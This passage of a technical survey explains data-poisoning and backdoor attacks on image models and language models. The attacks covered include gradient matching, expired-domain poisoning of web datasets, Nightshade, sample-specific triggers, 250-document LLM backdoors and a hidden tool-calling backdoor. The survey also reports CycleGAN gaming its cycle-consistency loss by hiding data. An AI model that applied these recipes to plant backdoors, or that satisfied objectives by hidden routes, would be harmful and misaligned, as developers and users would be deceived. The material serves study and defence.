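To prevent this separation, the researchers blended 30% of x* into each base picture and used 50 different base pictures. A colour value of 200 in the base and 100 in x* becomes 170, a change far larger than the usual budgets allow. On CIFAR-10, with a small network that started from pretrained weights, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog. Attacks meant to make it classify an airplane as a frog succeeded 53% of the time with randomly chosen airplanes and 70% with those the network had classified with the least confidence.

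### Surrounding the chosen picture

Feature collision also tends to fail when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network, because two pictures that collide in one network's feature space may be far apart in another's. The attack is more likely to work if a group of poisoned pictures surrounds x* in feature space. If a linear classifier gives three of them scores of 0.5, 2.0 and 0.8 for the label t, a point at their average gets a score of 1.1. More generally, if all the poisoned pictures are on one side of a linear boundary, every weighted average of them is on that side too.

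An earlier attack, Convex Polytope, searched for any weights that placed x* inside the group. It had no reason to continue once x* was just inside the edge, where a small difference between networks could put it outside again. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fixed all the weights at 1/k, which pulls x* to the centre:

minimise over p₁, …, pₖ: Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(x*) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(x*)‖².

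Here φᵢ is the feature space of the i-th surrogate network, and each pⱼ must stay within ε of its base picture. With ten poisoned pictures, fixed weights also cut the attack's running time from 603 minutes to 7.

The victims in the main tests retrained the last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. Attacks using five poisoned pictures, with changes of up to 0.1 (about 25 levels), succeeded 42.5% of the time on average across eight victim networks. Using ten pictures raised this to 57.75%. Success was 4.5% with a change limit of 0.01 and 40.4% with 0.05, but raising the limit to 0.2 gave only 39.75%. Most failures occurred because genuine pictures of x*'s own class lay close to x* in the victim's feature space, and more poisoned pictures can outnumber them. When the surrogates and the victim's feature extractor had no training pictures in common, success fell to between 20% and 25%.

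Matching the average features of several photographs of an object lets the attack work on the object rather than on one exact picture. Using five views of a car instead of one raised success on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%.

### Matching gradients

A victim who trains from scratch has no fixed feature space to aim at, because the features change throughout training. Geiping and colleagues aimed at the weight updates instead. They wanted the poisoned pictures to satisfy

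∇θJ(θ, x*, t) ≈ (1/P) Σᵢ ∇θJ(θ, xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ).

The left side is the gradient the victim would follow if x* were in the training set with the label t. If g* is this gradient and g is the gradient from the poisoned pictures, a training step of size α along −g changes the attacker's loss by about −α(g · g*). The loss therefore falls whenever the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. Gradient lengths vary a lot during training, so the attack matches only direction, by maximising the cosine similarity between g and g*.

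1. Take one network trained on clean data and keep its weights fixed.
2. Choose P training pictures that already have the label t, and give them random changes within the budget.
3. Apply random crops, shifts and flips, then adjust the pixels to increase the cosine similarity. Repeat this 250 times.
4. Start again from new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the best set.

The attacker computes the alignment for one set of weights, and it isn't guaranteed to last while another network trains. When the researchers trained a new network on the poisoned data, the alignment stayed positive throughout. When the victim used random crops and flips in training, allowing for them in the attack raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 32.5% to 91.25%.

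On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the training pictures by at most 8 levels succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Computing the changes took less than four GPU hours, compared with an estimated 500 GPU days for MetaPoison. The success rates come from only ten combinations of chosen picture and label, each tested on eight newly trained networks. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service whose models they could not inspect. When they altered 0.1% of the pictures by up to 32 levels, t was among the top five labels in all five runs but came first in only one.

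Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, recently repeated the three newer attacks on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned pictures out of 50,000 and 20 trials for each combination:

| Attack | What the victim does | 8 levels | 16 levels | 22 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Adapts a network known to the attacker | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Adapts a network known to the attacker | 100% | 100% | 95% |
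| Gradient matching | Trains from scratch | 75% | 95% | 100% |

Much of Bullseye Polytope's success comes from the attacker's knowledge of the victim's network. In an earlier benchmark, also limited to 8 levels, it succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's exact feature extractor. Success fell to 10% for the same type of network with different weights, and to 6% to 9% for other types. Gradient matching also depends on the type of network. Poisons computed on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on new ResNet-18s but only 8% on VGG11. When Geiping and colleagues computed the poisons on three types of network together, success on VGG11 rose to 35%.

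### Getting altered pictures into a web-scale dataset

All of these experiments assume that the victim will use the attacker's pictures. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could ensure this. Image collections such as LAION-400M are too big to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the domains on the list have since expired, and anyone can buy one and put different pictures at the old addresses.

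Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. In earlier experiments, some attacks on uncurated data had needed only that share, and sometimes less. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they studied. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. The attacker can't change the captions but can look for domains whose pictures already have suitable captions.

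Datasets built from regular snapshots of websites have a different weakness, because an attacker can change a page just before it is copied. Wikipedia articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out when to edit one. Moderators usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the altered version.

The maintainers can prevent the first attack by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each picture, but a picture that its owner has merely resized will also fail the check. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted this defense after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset.

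### Poisoning a word in an image generator

In a text-to-image model, the chosen input can be a word. Shan, Ding and colleagues (*Nightshade*, 2023) set out to make a model draw the wrong thing whenever a prompt contains a certain word. They proposed this as a way for artists and companies to deter AI developers from collecting their pictures against their wishes.

An attacker can poison even a training set of hundreds of millions of pictures, because few of the pictures concern any one word. In LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns each appear in under 0.04% of the captions. In a first test, the researchers paired captions about dogs with pictures of cats. It took 500 to 1,000 such pairs to corrupt a word, and a filter can easily find them because the captions don't match the pictures.

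Nightshade instead uses pictures that match their captions. To make a model draw cows when asked for cars, it perturbs photographs of cars so that their features move toward those of cows. Fifty of these pictures gave the attack a high probability of success against Stable Diffusion XL. The attack can work even when clean pictures outnumber the poisoned ones. Ordinary pictures of cars differ in content, composition and caption, so their effects on the weights partly cancel, while the attacker can make the poisoned ones all change the weights in the same direction.

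The effect also spreads to related words. Poisoning "fantasy art" changed the images for "dragon" and for the name of a fantasy artist. After 250 attacks on different prompts, the model could no longer produce meaningful images of anything.

A developer who can recognise the perturbations can discard or clean the pictures before training. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network that detected pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could remove much of the perturbation. Artists can't update the protection on copies that others have already downloaded.

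### Subliminal learning

The attacks above all use computed changes to the data, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that data can pass on a trait without them. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to give harmful answers, and its students gave some too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

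The effect also appeared in a small network for handwritten digits, which had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify MNIST digits using the first ten. The student started with the same random weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training included no digit images or labels, yet it classified more than half of the test digits correctly. A student with different starting weights did not learn to recognise digits this way.

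A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about GΔ, where G contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

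αGᵀGΔ,

with α a small positive number. The dot product of this change with Δ is α‖GΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or not at all, whatever the input shows. If the two networks start with different weights, most of the difference between their outputs comes from the starting points, and closing it need not move the student along Δ.

The experiments with language models fit this account, since traits passed between copies of the same model but usually not between different models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point, were an exception. The calculation covers only small changes and a student that matches the teacher's outputs directly, whereas the language-model students trained on text sampled from their teachers. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced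 much of the effect in such text to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written something else. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss mostly stopped the transfer, and even rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

Subliminal learning and gradient matching both depend on training steps that reduce one loss and also move the weights towards an unrelated goal. Gradient matching has to search for pixel changes that have this effect, but the altered pictures can then work on networks with other starting weights and, less reliably, on other types of network. In subliminal learning, the effect arises because the teacher and student share the same starting weights. There is no original data to alter and no limit on the size of the changes. The student picks up a general tendency of the teacher, such as a preference or the ability to read digits, but there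 is no known way to use this to choose the label a model gives one particular picture.

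## Planting an invisible trigger through training data

Gradient matching makes a network misclassify one picture that the attacker chose before training. A backdoor makes it misclassify any picture that contains the trigger. The network behaves normally on all other pictures, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor.

### From a white square to a faint overlay

The standard example is BadNets, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described in 2017:

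1. Choose a target label and a trigger, such as a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner.
2. Add the trigger to some training pictures from other classes, and change their labels to the target.
3. Wait for someone to train a network on the whole set in the usual way.
4. Add the trigger to any new picture, and the network will give it the target label.

The attacker needs no gradients and doesn't have to predict how training will go. If the target is "airplane", the altered pictures given that label might show cats, ships and trucks, with only the square in common. A network that links the square to "airplane" matches all their labels and loses no accuracy on ordinary pictures, which don't contain the square. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, repeated the attack with a larger patch on 200 ImageNet classes, poisoning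 10% of the training pictures. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures was 85.9%, compared with 85.8% for a network trained on clean data.

Anyone who looks through the training data can see the patch. Another attack from 2017 made it fainter by blending it into the picture:

x′ = (1 − λ)x + λτ,

where τ is the trigger and λ its opacity. With λ = 0.1, white raises a colour value of 200 to about 206 but a value of 0 to about 26, so the patch is still easy to see on a dark background. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) instead describes hiding text in the pictures and using that as the trigger. Shorter texts were harder for people to see but also harder for the network to learn.

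### A signal where pictures hardly vary

Tanay and colleagues used low-variance directions to tilt simple networks by hand. These directions are also a good place for a trigger, because even a faint signal stands out there. In the same 2018 work, the researchers planted such triggers in a modern convolutional network through its training data.

They sorted the directions in CIFAR-10 by variance and kept only the last ones, which together hold 0.5% of it. Projecting a photograph of an apple from another dataset onto these directions left a faint pattern, p. They used five apples in five separate experiments, and added ε times the pattern to training pictures, with

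ε = 3 × the 99th percentile of |p·x| over the training pictures.

Suppose p has length 1 and p·x lies between −1 and 1 for 99% of the training pictures. Then ε is 3, and adding 3p to these pictures moves p·x to between 2 and 4. A network can tell almost all altered pictures from clean ones by checking whether p·x is above 1.5.

With half of the training data altered, the networks classified 94.9% of clean test pictures correctly on average, compared with 95.2% for a network trained only on clean data. The pattern reliably set off the backdoor in these networks but had little effect on the clean one. The backdoor still worked when 1% or 0.1% of the data was altered, and became much weaker only at 0.01%. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so 0.1% is 50 pictures and 0.01% is five.

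The pattern acts as a universal perturbation, but the attacker chooses it first and training makes the network respond to it. Tanay and colleagues made the attack somewhat easier by starting the pattern at ten times its final strength and weakening it over the first 50 of 200 passes through the data. An attacker who can only supply a fixed set of pictures can't do this, and might need more than 0.1%.

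### A hidden code as the trigger

Li and colleagues used a hidden message as the trigger. They used the design of StegaStamp, a system for hiding codes in photographs, in which an encoder and a decoder are trained together.

1. Train the encoder to hide a short string in a picture with little visible change, while the decoder learns to read it back.
2. Choose a string to stand for the target label, such as the label's name or number.
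3. Hide the string in 10% of the training pictures, and change their labels to the target.
4. After someone has trained a classifier on the data, hide the same string in any picture that it should misread.

The encoder fits its changes to each picture, so the same string produces a different pattern in each one. The attack doesn't use the decoder after the first step, because the classifier itself learns to recognise the string. The hidden data then determines the classifier's answer.

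The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on the 200 ImageNet classes and 100% of the time on photographs of 100 celebrities. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one percentage point. Poisoning 2% of the training pictures was enough for a success rate above 95% on both datasets. An encoder trained on one dataset also worked on the other, so an attacker can reuse it.

The altered pictures look natural, but the changes are large by the usual measures. The L∞ norm of the changes was about 83 levels on ImageNet, and the PSNR of 27.2 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 11 levels. The blended patch had a much better PSNR, 45.8 dB, even though it was easier to see.

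Many defences of the time assumed that every poisoned picture contains the same trigger. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest fixed pattern that makes a network give that label to pictures of other classes. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the network probably has a backdoor. The search recovered something like the white patch used in BadNets, but found only meaningless shapes when the trigger was the hidden string. Another defence, STRIP, mixes a suspicious picture with various others. A fixed patch keeps forcing the same answer, but a pattern fitted to one picture tends to lose its effect, so the answers vary as they would for a clean picture.

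To test how specific the patterns were, Li and colleagues added the pattern made for one picture to a different picture. The success rate fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but stayed at 98.1% on faces, probably because the faces are so similar.

A poisoned picture can also carry a hidden message that warns people about the poison. Dataset owners sometimes poison their own data, either to prove later that a model was trained on it or to deter unauthorised use. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, add a watermark that authorised users can detect with a secret key. The detector multiplies the picture's values by those of the key and adds up the results, and marked pictures get higher totals. If the watermark and the poison use separate colour values, a marked picture outscores a clean one with probability above 1 − 2ω once the watermark covers more than

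(2/ε²) · ln(1/ω)

values. For a probability of 90% and changes of 16 levels, this is about 1,520 values, or half of a CIFAR-10 picture.

### Moving pictures away from clean data

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without looking for its trigger, by training the network further on clean pictures. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, designed a trigger to survive this. Their starting point is an ideal classifier trained on data of which a share ρ is poisoned. Let r be the density of clean pictures at some point in the space of images, divided by the density of triggered ones. If clean pictures at that point never have the target label, the classifier gives that label a probability of

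ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)r).

With 1% of the data poisoned, the probability is 1% if r = 1, 50% if r = 0.01 and 91% if r = 0.001. The attack therefore trains a generator that changes each picture by at most 4 levels and moves it into a region where clean pictures are rare. Further training on clean pictures should have little effect there.

The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 before and after such a defence, which used a clean set 2% the size of the training set.

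| Attack | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% → 0.2% | 100% → 0.0% | 100% → 5.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 48.3% → 0.0% | 84.1% → 0.2% | 98.1% → 0.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 97.8% → 60.2% | 100% → 79.4% | 100% → 87.8% |

The hidden string escaped defences that look for a fixed pattern, but further training removed it almost completely. It also needed a larger share of the data than BadNets did. Wang and colleagues' trigger held up much better, but SampDetox, a defence that tries to find and remove poisoned pictures before training, reduced the trigger's success rate to 17%.

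### Triggers in correctly labelled pictures

In all the attacks above, the poisoned pictures have wrong labels, which a person checking the data may notice. A clean-label backdoor puts the trigger only into pictures that already belong to the target class. The network is then less likely to learn the trigger, because the visible content predicts the label anyway. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted BadNets in this way, and the attack succeeded only 6% of the time on average across six small datasets.

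A clean-label trigger has to stand out from everything else in the pictures. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, worked out which fixed pattern does this best, without training a network or looking at any pictures. They score a pattern δ by

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ,

where Σ describes how pixel values vary together in natural pictures. The score is high if the pattern lies in directions of low variance.

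If two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, they usually get lighter or darker together, so their difference varies much less than their sum. Making both lighter by ε gives a score of 2ε²/1.9, or about 1.05ε². Making one lighter and the other darker by ε gives 2ε²/0.1 = 20ε², nineteen times as much. For a whole picture, the best pattern is a checkerboard of lighter and darker pixels, under Yang and colleagues' assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

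Adding this pattern to 20 CIFAR-10 training pictures (0.04%), with changes of up to 10 levels, gave a success rate of 95.7%. Exceeding 83% on a 100-class version of ImageNet took 520 pictures and changes of up to 16 levels. Yang and colleagues tested 19 defences, and none consistently removed the backdoor without making the network substantially less useful. However, *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) points out that compressing an image discards much of its fine detail, which can severely weaken triggers that rely on very fine patterns.

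Generated pictures offer another way in. Developers who have few training pictures sometimes use an image generator such as Stable Diffusion to make variations of them. The generator works on a compressed version of the picture, adds noise to it and then removes the noise in many steps. Xiang and colleagues' attack changes this compressed version, z, partway through:

z′ = (1 + w)z + b.

The values w and b are the same for all poisoned pictures. The attacker tunes them until a surrogate classifier gives the target label, then uses them while generating pictures of the target class. The remaining steps turn z′ into a natural-looking picture that fits its label. The same trigger inside the generator can therefore appear as a different pattern of pixels in each picture.

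The tests assumed that developers would have four generated pictures for every original, and the attacker poisoned a fifth of the target class's combined data. For a dataset with ten classes of equal size, that is 2% of the training pictures. The attack's success rate averaged 71.7%, ranging from 39.9% on a dataset of 196 car models to 98.3% on a small version of CIFAR-10. The best earlier attack averaged 25.3% on natural pictures and 18.4% when the researchers applied it to generated ones.

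Xiang and colleagues also told 20 people what triggers typically look like and asked them to pick the poisoned picture from each group of five. They chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, close to the 80% expected from random guessing.

### How many poisoned examples does it take?

Most of these studies report the share of the data that the attacker poisoned. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of attacks on language models depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, so a larger training set did not force the attacker to poison more. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as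 much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour and the kind of training. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a language model with 4 billion parameters call software tools without the user's knowledge. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor would survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

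Earlier work found similar evidence for images. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) planted a visible patch in CLIP's training data. The attack worked about equally well with 300 poisoned images among 50,000 training examples and among 3 million. With 75 poisoned images, the effect held until the training set reached about a million examples, then weakened. So the number of poisoned images needed may also stay nearly constant as the training set grows, as long as it is high enough to begin with.

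The formula for an ideal classifier suggests a reason. If clean pictures never contain the trigger, r is 0 and the classifier gives the target label a probability of 100%, however small the poisoned share is. A real network still has to see enough examples to learn to associate the trigger with the label.

That number varies between experiments. *CleanCLIP* (2023) reports a 95% success rate with 75 poisoned pictures among about 3 million, whereas Carlini and Terzis reached only about 50% with 300.

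Other work on images mostly keeps the amount of clean data fixed, so it can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports that image triggers that worked poorly in the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 at 1% poisoning became reliable at about 5%. For image generators, *TooBad* (2026) reports that the success rate of an imperceptible trigger rose from 68.4% at 0.2% poisoning to 93% at 1%. But more poisoning doesn't always make an attack more successful. In *Losing Control* (2025), Lapid and Dubin used a visible logo to attack ControlNet, an add-on that lets an outline guide an image generator. In one test, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with 10 poisoned pictures among 1,000, but only 74% with 50.

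## How an image translator learned to hide its input in its output

The attacks and backdoors described so far were deliberate, but CycleGAN, an image translator from 2017, learned to hide data in its output without an attacker. CycleGAN can turn aerial photographs into street maps, and its maps contain a faint pattern from which a second network can rebuild the photograph, including details that street maps don't show.

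### Two translators and two discriminators

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns to convert one kind of picture into another without matching pairs. Nobody has photographs of a horse and a zebra in the same pose, for example. CycleGAN needs only a collection of each kind of picture, and it trains two translators together. In the maps task, F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and G turns a map y into a photograph G(y).

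Two more networks, called discriminators, learn to tell real images from generated ones, one for maps and the other for photographs. Each discriminator scores overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels and learns to give real patches a 1 and generated ones a 0. Training adjusts F to minimise (D(F(x)) − 1)², where D is the map discriminator's score, so F's maps become harder to tell from real ones.

Realism alone isn't enough, because F could turn every photograph into a convincing map of somewhere else. Zhu and colleagues therefore added the cycle-consistency loss, which penalises the translators for failing to recover a picture after a round trip:

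L_cyc = E‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁.

Here ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between colour values, and E is the average over the training pictures. The full objective is the two realism losses plus λ times L_cyc, with λ = 10. Using L_cyc is like checking a French translation by translating it back. If F leaves a road out of the map, G shouldn't be able to put it back, so L_cyc should make F keep the road.

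Both parts of the objective mattered. In turning street photographs into maps of labelled regions, such as "road" and "car", the full method labelled 58% of pixels correctly. Training with the cycle-consistency loss alone gave 10%. Training with the realism losses alone gave 53%, but the network produced the same label map for every photograph.

Zhu and colleagues also noticed that the round trip produced pictures very close to the originals, even when one kind of picture contained far more detail than the other, as photographs do compared with maps. They did not explain how this was possible.

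### One map fits many photographs

A street map shows neither the colour of a roof nor the position of each tree, so many different photographs have the same correct map. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are two such photographs and y is their map. If F outputs exactly y for both, G receives the same input twice and must give the same answer. Whatever that answer is,

‖G(y) − x₁‖₁ + ‖G(y) − x₂‖₁ ≥ ‖x₁ − x₂‖₁.

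If a roof has a brightness of 200 in one photograph and 100 in the other, a translator that uses only the visible map will make errors on the two photographs that add up to at least 100 for each pixel of the roof.

But F can draw the first roof with a grey value of 230 and the second with 231, and the two maps still look the same to a person. If G learns to turn this one-level difference into a difference of 100, both errors can fall to zero.

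### What the hidden signal looks like

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that CycleGAN does something similar. They trained it for 500 passes through about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then tested it on photographs it had not seen. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. CycleGAN made the roof solid grey in the map, but the dots reappeared in the right places when G turned the map back into a photograph. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other collections of pictures.

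The researchers then increased the contrast within each small area of the map. This revealed a fine texture in regions that had looked empty. A real map processed the same way did not have this texture.

To find out how fragile this texture was, they added random noise z to the maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed:

V = E‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁.

On average across 50 photographs, the noise had nearly its maximum effect at a standard deviation of only 3 levels out of 256. Saving the map as an ordinary JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction.

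When the noise made neighbouring pixels lighter or darker together, V quickly dropped to its minimum. G therefore responds mostly to fine differences between nearby pixels and much less to the broad shapes that a person sees as the map.

For another experiment, Chu and colleagues edited a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, and then made a second version with the tree in a different place. Let Δ′ and Δ″ be the changes that the two edits caused in F's map. When the researchers added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws. For changes this small, G is roughly linear:

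G(F(x) + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ G(F(x)) + (effect of Δ′) + (effect of Δ″).

Scaling a change up or down scaled its effect on the photograph roughly in proportion. Tanay and colleagues' steganogram decoder uses the same kind of linear amplification, but they designed it by hand.

The code does not simply use one pattern for "tree". The change to the map spread far beyond the tree's location, although G still drew the tree when the researchers removed the distant part of the change. When they added Δ′ to a completely different map, G did not always draw a tree, and the photograph sometimes had visible flaws.

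### Getting a chosen photograph from almost any map

If tiny changes to a map can alter the photograph so much, an attacker should be able to choose the photograph. Chu and colleagues picked a target photograph x* and looked for

y* = argmin over y of ‖G(y) − x*‖,

starting gradient descent from an unrelated map y₀. Nothing in this formula limits the size of the change. Even so, the search ended at a map that looked the same as y₀, and G turned it into the chosen photograph. This worked from virtually any starting map. The result is a targeted perturbation whose target is a whole picture, with a separate value for every pixel, instead of a label or a sentence.

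### Training as an attack with a cooperative victim

The formula for the attack closely resembles the part of the cycle-consistency loss that starts from a photograph:

- The attacker changes a map y to reduce ‖G(y) − x*‖, and G stays fixed.
- Training changes the weights of F to reduce ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, and G's weights change too.

Chu and colleagues therefore describe training as a continual attack on G. An attacker must run a new search for each picture, whereas F learns to produce a suitable map in a single pass. Gradient descent on the pixels finds such maps easily, so they consider it nearly certain that gradient descent on F's weights does too.

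Training makes G more sensitive to F's perturbations, because both networks are trained to rebuild the photograph. In an ordinary attack, the victim's weights don't change, and a defender who retrains the network does so to make it more resistant. In the roof example, G turns a difference of one level into 100. If G learns to amplify twice as strongly, F needs a difference of only half a level, which the discriminator is less likely to detect. Chu and colleagues found that the change needed for a convincing attack did shrink as training went on, and they took this as a sign that G was cooperating.

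The argument has two gaps. Chu and colleagues did not compare the patterns that F produces with those found by the attack, so the two could work differently inside G. They also did not compare G with a network trained without the cycle-consistency loss, and a translator might become more sensitive during training simply because it learns to draw finer detail.

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, come closer to such a comparison. They trained one version of CycleGAN with a method that discourages hiding but adds no noise to the maps. On scenes from a video game, this version was less than half as sensitive to noise as the ordinary one (213 against 447 on their scale). On aerial photographs, it was only slightly less sensitive (235 against 251). The modified version also gave less weight to the cycle-consistency loss, so these results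 support the idea of cooperation but do not isolate its cause.

### Why autoencoders are harder to attack

Other networks that output whole pictures are harder to steer than G. An autoencoder squeezes a picture into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and then rebuilds the picture from it. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution for the code instead of a single value. An attacker can try to give an altered picture the latent code of a target picture:

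minimise over δ: Δ(z(x + δ), z(x_target)) + C‖δ‖.

Here z is the latent code, Δ measures the difference between two codes, and C sets how heavily distortion is penalized, much as the constant c does in attacks on classifiers.

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried this with 25 pairs of pictures of handwritten digits and 25 pairs of house numbers, using 100 values of C for each pair. Changes as small as those that fool a classifier barely altered the rebuilt pictures. The researchers had to distort the input heavily to bring the output close to the target. The output changed nearly in proportion to the input, so a little more distortion never suddenly produced the target.

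Tabacof and colleagues also saw this proportion in the raw scores of classifiers, as Carlini and Wagner had. An attack on a classifier still benefits from the sudden change of label, whereas an attack on an autoencoder has to make the output match the target in every pixel.

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, had more success, but their changes were larger than those CycleGAN needs. They imagine two people who use an autoencoder to compress the pictures they exchange. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, which the receiver's decoder reconstructs as a request for money. In one test on house numbers, with a "0" as the target, 11 of 12 altered pictures came out as zeros. But two of the 12 inputs already looked like zeros, and two more could pass for either digit. The average root-mean-square change in the house-number tests was 0.051,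 or about 13 levels if colour values run from 0 to 1.

An autoencoder's design also affects how well it resists attack. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) scored resistance on a scale up to 100. A simple variational autoencoder scored 25 against attacks on its latent code and 27 against attacks on its output. A model that draws the picture in 16 steps, attending to one part at a time, scored 95 against the first kind of attack but only 47 against the second.

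Chu and colleagues attribute CycleGAN's greater vulnerability to the cycle-consistency loss. This is plausible, because an autoencoder's training does not reward the encoder for reacting strongly to invisible patterns in its input. However, the experiments used different networks and images, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from the loss.

### Why the discriminator missed the signal

The texture that Chu and colleagues made visible was absent from the real map they used for comparison, so the discriminator could in principle have learned to detect it. Bashkirova and colleagues suggest that the discriminator's task was too hard, because it never receives a real and a generated picture of the same content. CycleGAN's discriminator therefore can't compare F's map of a street directly with the real map of that street. It has to learn what maps in general look like and then detect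 a deviation of a few levels.

F can also gain from a hidden pattern that the discriminator partly detects. Suppose the discriminator gives F's maps a score of 0.5, for a realism loss of (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. If a hidden pattern lowers the score to 0.3, the realism loss rises by 0.24, to 0.49. But if the pattern also reduces the average error in the rebuilt photograph by 0.05, the weighted error falls by 0.5, because the objective multiplies that error by 10. The total loss therefore falls by 0.26. Training will also favour versions of the pattern that are harder to detect.

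Bashkirova and colleagues found that reducing the weight on the round trip for the more detailed kind of picture could improve results substantially, but on the video game scenes, smaller weights made the ordinary CycleGAN's translations unreliable.

A discriminator that checks only realism can also miss errors that anyone comparing input and output would see. In *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), Utz, Weise and colleagues used CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei into artificial microscope pictures. In one severe case, the microscope picture showed a single nucleus, yet the second translator recovered almost the whole drawing, with its many nuclei. A picture with one nucleus can look just as real as one with twenty, so the discriminator had little basis for rejecting it.

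### A low loss by an unintended route

Zhu and colleagues wanted maps that show what is in the photograph, but the cycle-consistency loss measures whether G can recover the photograph from the map. When a person does the translating, a map that allows this recovery usually also shows what is in the photograph, because a person can use only what is visible. A pair of networks can recover the photograph from a map that doesn't show its contents, and training then reduces the loss without improving the map.

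AI safety researchers use the term specification gaming when a system meets its objective as written but not as intended. Chu and colleagues put "cheat" in quotation marks, and nothing in the experiments suggests that either translator understands rules or deception. Gradient descent adjusted the weights of both networks to reduce a single loss, and a map with a hidden code reduced it further than a plain map could. Chu and colleagues recommend caution with any loss that passes one network's output through another, because the first may learn to exploit the second's response to adversarial examples.

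Such a code can also arise when the task is possible. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another, in the same pose and against the same background. Each picture had one correct translation, which contained everything needed to recover the original, but they still found signs of hiding. The drawings of nuclei are a similar case, since a microscope picture could easily show where each nucleus is. Hiding the information was apparently easier to learn than drawing it.

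Hidden data can also cover up obvious mistakes in the translation. In one video game scene, CycleGAN coloured a car partly as a building and partly as a tree in its map of labelled regions, but the rebuilt scene still showed the original car. A developer who compared only the original and rebuilt scenes would have thought the translation was excellent.

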